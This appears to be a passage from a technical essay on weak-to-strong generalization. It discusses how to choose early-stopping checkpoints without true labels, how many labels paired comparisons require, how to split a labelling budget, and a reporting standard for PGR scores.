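A supervisor could train with one of the finished methods without true labels. The transfer results are the best guide to what that supervisor would gain, and they range from 0.94 down to a loss, with some help from tuning. As with hyperparameters, developers could search on tasks that people can check and then use the best method on a new task, as long as the student's own judgement is good enough on that task.

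A supervisor without true labels would be in a much worse position to run this search. The obvious substitute score is agreement with the supervisor, which would reward copying the supervisor's errors, as it does in weak-label stopping. The PGR of 0.97 therefore doesn't estimate what a search without true labels would achieve, because the search that produced it used them at every step.

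## What can be chosen without true labels

A supervisor who can't check the answers still has to decide when to stop training. Choosing the checkpoint that agrees most with the weak labels favours models that copy those labels, including their errors. Even a more sophisticated score computed from unlabelled inputs can't fully avoid this problem, because those inputs lack some of the information it would need.

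### What unlabelled inputs leave open

Take two checkpoints, s₁ and s₂, and let f be the true answers. A checkpoint's risk is its mean squared distance from f. Write ‖s‖² for the average of s² over the inputs, and ⟨f, s⟩ for the average of f times s. Expanding the squares gives

risk(s₁) − risk(s₂) = ‖s₁‖² − ‖s₂‖² − 2⟨f, s₁ − s₂⟩

A trainer can compute the first two terms by running both checkpoints on unlabelled inputs. The last term depends on f and cannot be computed from unlabelled inputs, however many there are. Replacing f with the weak labels is equivalent to weak-label stopping, because the formula then selects whichever checkpoint is closer to the supervisor.

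The two-direction linear model shows how much this matters. The supervisor's coefficients are 1 and 0.8. The student's are 0.90 and 0.16 at t = 2.3, and 1.00 and 0.51 at t = 10. Until now the second direction has been an error, but it could equally be part of the truth that the student is slow to learn:

| True coefficients | Terms the trainer can compute | Term that depends on f | Difference in risk | Better checkpoint |
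|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | −0.42 | +0.20 | −0.22 | t = 2.3 |
| 1 and 0.8 | −0.42 | +0.75 | +0.33 | t = 10 |

The checkpoints, inputs and weak labels are the same in both rows. Without true labels, the trainer can't tell whether the student is copying an error or still learning the task.

In November 2026, Li and Cai used the same identity in *Accuracy Is Not Value* to study a related choice, which of several supervisors a student should learn from. In their example, each input carries three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The student can represent u and z but not v. One supervisor predicts 2u + z + v and the other −2u + z − v, so their students learn 2u + z and −2u + z. The truth is either ½u + v or its exact opposite:

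| Risk | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

A trainer without true labels cannot tell the two worlds apart, but a different student is better in each. Student 1 improves on its supervisor in only one of them. Mixing the two supervisors' labels equally is the safest choice, but in each world its risk is still 0.25 higher than that of the best mixture.

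Li and Cai's proofs cover squared error and linear students whose stopping time doesn't depend on the labels. They are about choosing a supervisor, so applying them to checkpoints is an inference. The identity still applies to checkpoints because the algebra holds for any two fixed functions, including two saved copies of a language model. Comparing accuracy on a two-class task also requires some label information. When two checkpoints give different answers, exactly one is right, so unlabelled inputs show how often the checkpoints differ but not which is more accurate.

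Extra assumptions can partly make up for missing labels. For example, if the supervisors are least-squares fits on known features, their predictions determine part of the truth, but we have no such equations for language-model supervisors. Models can also be ranked without labels, for instance by how confident their predictions are, but *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which such scores had little or even negative correlation with accuracy on new data. Any workable stopping rule therefore needs information from another source.

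### A schedule fixed in advance

Fixing the number of steps before training needs no labels for the new task. It works if the student learns the task and copies the weak supervisor's errors at roughly the same speeds as in the earlier runs used to choose that number.

A rough match may be enough. In the two-direction model with the original error, the risk is 0.037 at the best stopping time, 0.108 at half that time and 0.087 at twice that time, all far below the supervisor's 0.64. This tolerance comes from the tenfold difference in speed between the signal and the error. With errors that are easy to detect, such as flipped labels on the longest prompts, the stopping time would need to be much more accurate.

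The effect of a training schedule also depends on the amount of data. Oh and colleagues trained their small networks in batches of 256, so one epoch is a single step with 75 weak labels, 8 steps with 2,000 and 79 steps with 20,000. Only the run with 20,000 labels showed the early peak and later decline. A rule that stopped that run at the right moment might have stopped the student with 2,000 labels too early, because that student needed longer training to overtake its supervisor.

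A schedule can set the number of training epochs from the size of the data set, without looking at any label. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) used a schedule modeled on the one OpenAI's fine-tuning service used in August 2024. It trained for three epochs on sets of 30 to 1,023 examples and for longer on smaller sets, such as five epochs on 20 examples. Such a schedule can't respond to the type of error in the labels, which can affect how quickly the model copies the errors as much as the size of the data set does.

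### Settings carried over from tasks with known answers

A developer who tunes the stopping time on tasks that people can check assumes that the task they can't check will behave the same way. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues more generally that when a model must work on a kind of data absent from training, choosing its settings is itself a learning problem and requires assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data.

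Learning rates are often chosen with true labels. Mallen and Belrose tuned theirs with true labels on two tasks, product reviews and BoolQ, and then used the same values elsewhere. EleutherAI's replication used the same supervisor and student models with identical learning rates, so those rates probably came from true labels too, even though its stopping rule did not. The effect is likely to be small, since each model used one learning rate for all the data sets.

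*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tests how far something learned from known answers will transfer. Its researchers took the student they had trained on ARC's science questions to predict which questions it can answer, and measured how well its predictions ranked questions from other tasks. A score of 50% is what guessing would achieve:

| Task | Predictor trained on the same task | Predictor trained on ARC |
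|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 92.1% | 89.3% |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 88.0% | 79.9% |
| BoolQ (reading) | 85.1% | 79.0% |
| Winogrande (commonsense) | 73.4% | 63.6% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 69.3% | 47.7% |

The paper describes this as decent generalisation to other tasks, which is fair for the first three rows. On GSM8K, however, the transferred predictor did slightly worse than guessing. This is partly because GSM8K is hard to predict even with its own answers, but transfer also removed what signal there was.

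Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter for weak labels transferred better when the task format stayed the same. They trained it on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, and used it on five other multiple-choice sets, where about 98% of the labels it kept were correct. In five of eight supervisor-student combinations, students trained on the filtered labels were statistically indistinguishable from ones trained on true labels, and in a sixth they were better. The filter worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

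To estimate how much accuracy is lost when a stopping time is transferred between tasks, a developer could treat some checkable tasks as if they were uncheckable. The developer would tune the stopping time on all but one task, train on the remaining task with that stopping time, and only then use its true labels to measure accuracy. The developer would repeat this for each task. The results would not show whether tasks beyond human competence follow the same pattern.

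### The price of a small clean set

If a few true labels are available for the task itself, the trainer can use them to compare checkpoints directly. Scoring two checkpoints on the same questions takes far fewer labels than scoring them on separate ones. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that this is because the standard test for paired results, McNemar's test, uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

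Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of questions needed. For a two-class task, let D be the share of inputs on which the checkpoints disagree and δ the difference in their accuracy. The formula becomes

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²) / δ²

The value 1.96 sets a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two equally good checkpoints, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In the earlier example, the student lost 90 corrections between two checkpoints and its accuracy fell by 7.6 points. If those checkpoints disagree on 15% of inputs, then N = 7.85 × 0.144 / 0.00578, or about 200 true labels.

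Smaller differences cost far more:

| Difference in accuracy | Inputs on which the checkpoints disagree | True labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 points | 15% | About 200 |
| 4 points | 15% | About 730 |
| 2 points | 15% | About 2,900 |
| 2 points | 5% | About 970 |

If the supervisor and ceiling are 20 points apart, a two-point difference is worth 10 PGR points. True-label stopping beat weak-label stopping by that amount on the original language benchmarks, so reliably detecting an advantage of that size could take one to three thousand true labels.

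The trainer can use fewer labels in two ways. One is to run both checkpoints and collect labels only where they disagree, which cuts the number in the first row from about 200 to about 30. The other is to accept less certainty. Picking a checkpoint doesn't require a statistically significant result, and with 50 randomly chosen labels the better of these two checkpoints would score higher roughly nine times in ten.

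Comparing more candidates takes more labels. To compare every pair among ten checkpoints, a standard correction divides the 5% by the 45 pairs, which raises the number of labels needed from 200 to about 420. That may be more than necessary for checkpoints from one run, because they have so much in common. Li and Cai's *Accuracy Is Not Value* simulates how many clean labels it takes to decide which supervisors' students will improve on them. When the question was the same for every supervisor, about 100 labels were enough for either 2 or 256 supervisors. When the questions were unrelated, the number rose from 175 for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

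Kay and colleagues extend labelling disagreements to many candidate models. Their method, CODA, starts from the models' consensus, estimates how likely each model is to be the best, and selects the example whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which is best. On 26 tasks, it found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time.

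Checkpoints from a single student could be a harder case for CODA. If most of them come from late in the run, their consensus will include the supervisor's errors, and CODA will initially favour the checkpoints that reproduce those errors. True labels would correct this, but it might take more than 25 of them.

### Choosing with true labels or training on them

Any true label used to choose a checkpoint could have been used to train the student instead. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argue that a method tuned on extra labelled examples should therefore be compared with one trained on all the labels, including those used for tuning. Zhu and colleagues made that comparison for weak supervision in their controlled tests, and training directly on the labels usually worked better.

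Very small labelled sets also work poorly for selection. Perez and colleagues gave language models five labelled examples and used the same five to choose among about a dozen prompts per task. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. Across all sizes, this kind of selection closed 20–40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. A trainer choosing checkpoints with only five true labels would face the same noise, although checkpoints differ from prompts.

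Mallen and Belrose turned the dilemma into a question of budget. They set the price of a true label at $1 and a weak label at $0.10, in an invented currency. Their student, Llama 3 8B, trained on weak labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B and then on true ones. The labels used for validation counted towards the budget too. Averaged over three tasks, the best mixtures were:

| Budget | Accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
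|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a budget of $257, the best mixture is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 true ones. A trainer who has that many weak labels and can afford 200 true ones is in this middle range, where the student does best by learning from both. When Mallen and Belrose bought true labels for the examples on which the weakly trained student was least certain, accuracy at this budget rose from 77% to 79%, though this is within the variation between runs.

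Each stage of the experiment used the same kind of labels for early stopping as for training, so true labels didn't determine when the weak stage ended. The experiment therefore doesn't directly compare using true labels to choose a stopping point with training on them, but it does suggest a reason to favour training. Earlier probe experiments found that the right answer was still easy to read from a student's activations after weak training, so a final stage of training on true labels might recover some lost corrections and make the stopping point less important.

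Stronger students further strengthen the case for training on the true labels. On MMLU, 256 true labels were not reliably enough for Llama 3 8B, but they brought out most of what Llama 3 70B knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten labels, the fewest that OpenAI's service accepted, although its earlier training by OpenAI may have made the task unusually easy. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may need even fewer labels.

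Later work divides the budget in other ways:

- *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) adapts hate-speech classifiers to new data. It compares true labels alone with a mixture of machine-made and true labels, at equal budgets of up to 2,000 true labels. Each purchased label replaces the machine-made one for that example, and the classifier then trains again from its original starting point.
- *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) buys expert labels where a model is too uncertain. Using GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved about 14% or 8% of the expert labels, while sending each article to the more suitable of the two saved about 42%.
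- *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?* (2026) derives a break-even point for cheap labels that reveal only a weighted average of K quantities. They deserve part of the budget only if their information per unit of cost, relative to that of detailed labels, exceeds K.

As an example of the break-even rule, suppose K is 2, both kinds of label are equally noisy, the average weights both quantities equally, and a detailed label costs ten times as much as a coarse one. The ratio is 10 × 0.5, or 5, which is above 2. The best plan spends a sixth of the budget on coarse labels and lowers the error by 10%. If K is 4, the ratio drops to 2.5 and coarse labels aren't worth buying.

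That theory assumes that cheap labels are noisy but not systematically wrong. A supervisor's systematic errors don't average out however many labels the trainer buys, so the rule probably overvalues weak labels. Buying labels where the model is uncertain has a similar weakness, because it can miss mistakes the model makes confidently.

### True-label stopping as a measurement

Stopping on true labels is useful in an experiment, even though a real supervisor couldn't do it, because comparing the best checkpoint with the last one distinguishes two kinds of failure. If the best checkpoint is no better than the last, no stopping rule could have helped that run, and the problem lies in the labels, the loss or the student. If it is much better, the student corrected errors and then lost the corrections, so a better stopping rule is worth looking for.

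The score doesn't measure everything the student knows, because training with another loss or using a probe might bring out more. Luck can still inflate the score.

The objection to true-label stopping is that a method has to include a way of choosing its settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call an algorithm without one incomplete. They permit "oracle" results, which use labels from the test setting, as long as researchers mark them clearly and limit access to those labels. Without a limit, a researcher could train on them. For their own oracle results, they allowed 20 queries per algorithm and scored only the final checkpoint of each run. True-label stopping breaks the final-checkpoint rule because it also scores earlier checkpoints, and each one is another query.

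A score obtained by early stopping on true labels is good evidence of what a student could do at some point in a run, but poor evidence of what a supervisor without those labels would get. It is also unfair to compare that score with one from a method that stopped on weak labels.

A supervisor with a perfect stopping rule would still need some true answers. EleutherAI points out that even if a student happens to generalise as intended, someone has to verify that it did, which requires a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

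### A reporting standard

For the invented run used to compare stopping rules, a full report might look like this:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| PGR at the final checkpoint | 0.430, at step 600 |
| PGR with weak-label stopping | 0.480, at step 400 |
| PGR with true-label stopping, marked as a diagnostic | 0.575, at step 200 |
| Agreement on wrong labels at steps 100, 200, 400 and 600 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.61, 0.62 |
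| Agreement on correct labels at the same steps | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.96 |
| True labels used to choose anything | 1,000, for the diagnostic score only |
| Source of the other settings | Learning rate tuned with true labels on two other tasks |
| Final test | 2,000 new questions, scored once after all choices |

The three PGRs should be reported together because their differences are informative. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measures possible leakage as the gap between oracle selection and ordinary selection. Here that gap is 0.095. If a new method raises only the weak-label score, it has made it easier to choose when to stop but has not improved the student's best checkpoint.

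A report of how often the student agrees with the supervisor's wrong labels should also give how often it agrees with the correct ones, since a student that has merely become erratic would agree less with both. On tasks with more than two classes, the report should also include the student's accuracy on the examples the supervisor labels incorrectly.

Researchers should count all the true labels they used for any purpose, including tuning on other tasks, training a filter and comparing methods they later dropped. If the total is more than a few dozen, they should also report how a student trained directly on those labels performs. If they used a scoring service in a search, they should also report the number of submissions.

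None of these decisions can use the final test set. Researchers can use one labelled set to find the best checkpoint and to plot agreement by step, then score the three chosen checkpoints on the untouched test set. Repeating the whole procedure gives more realistic error bars than repeating only the last training run. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole procedure three times, with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits each time, so that their error bars included the randomness of the search.
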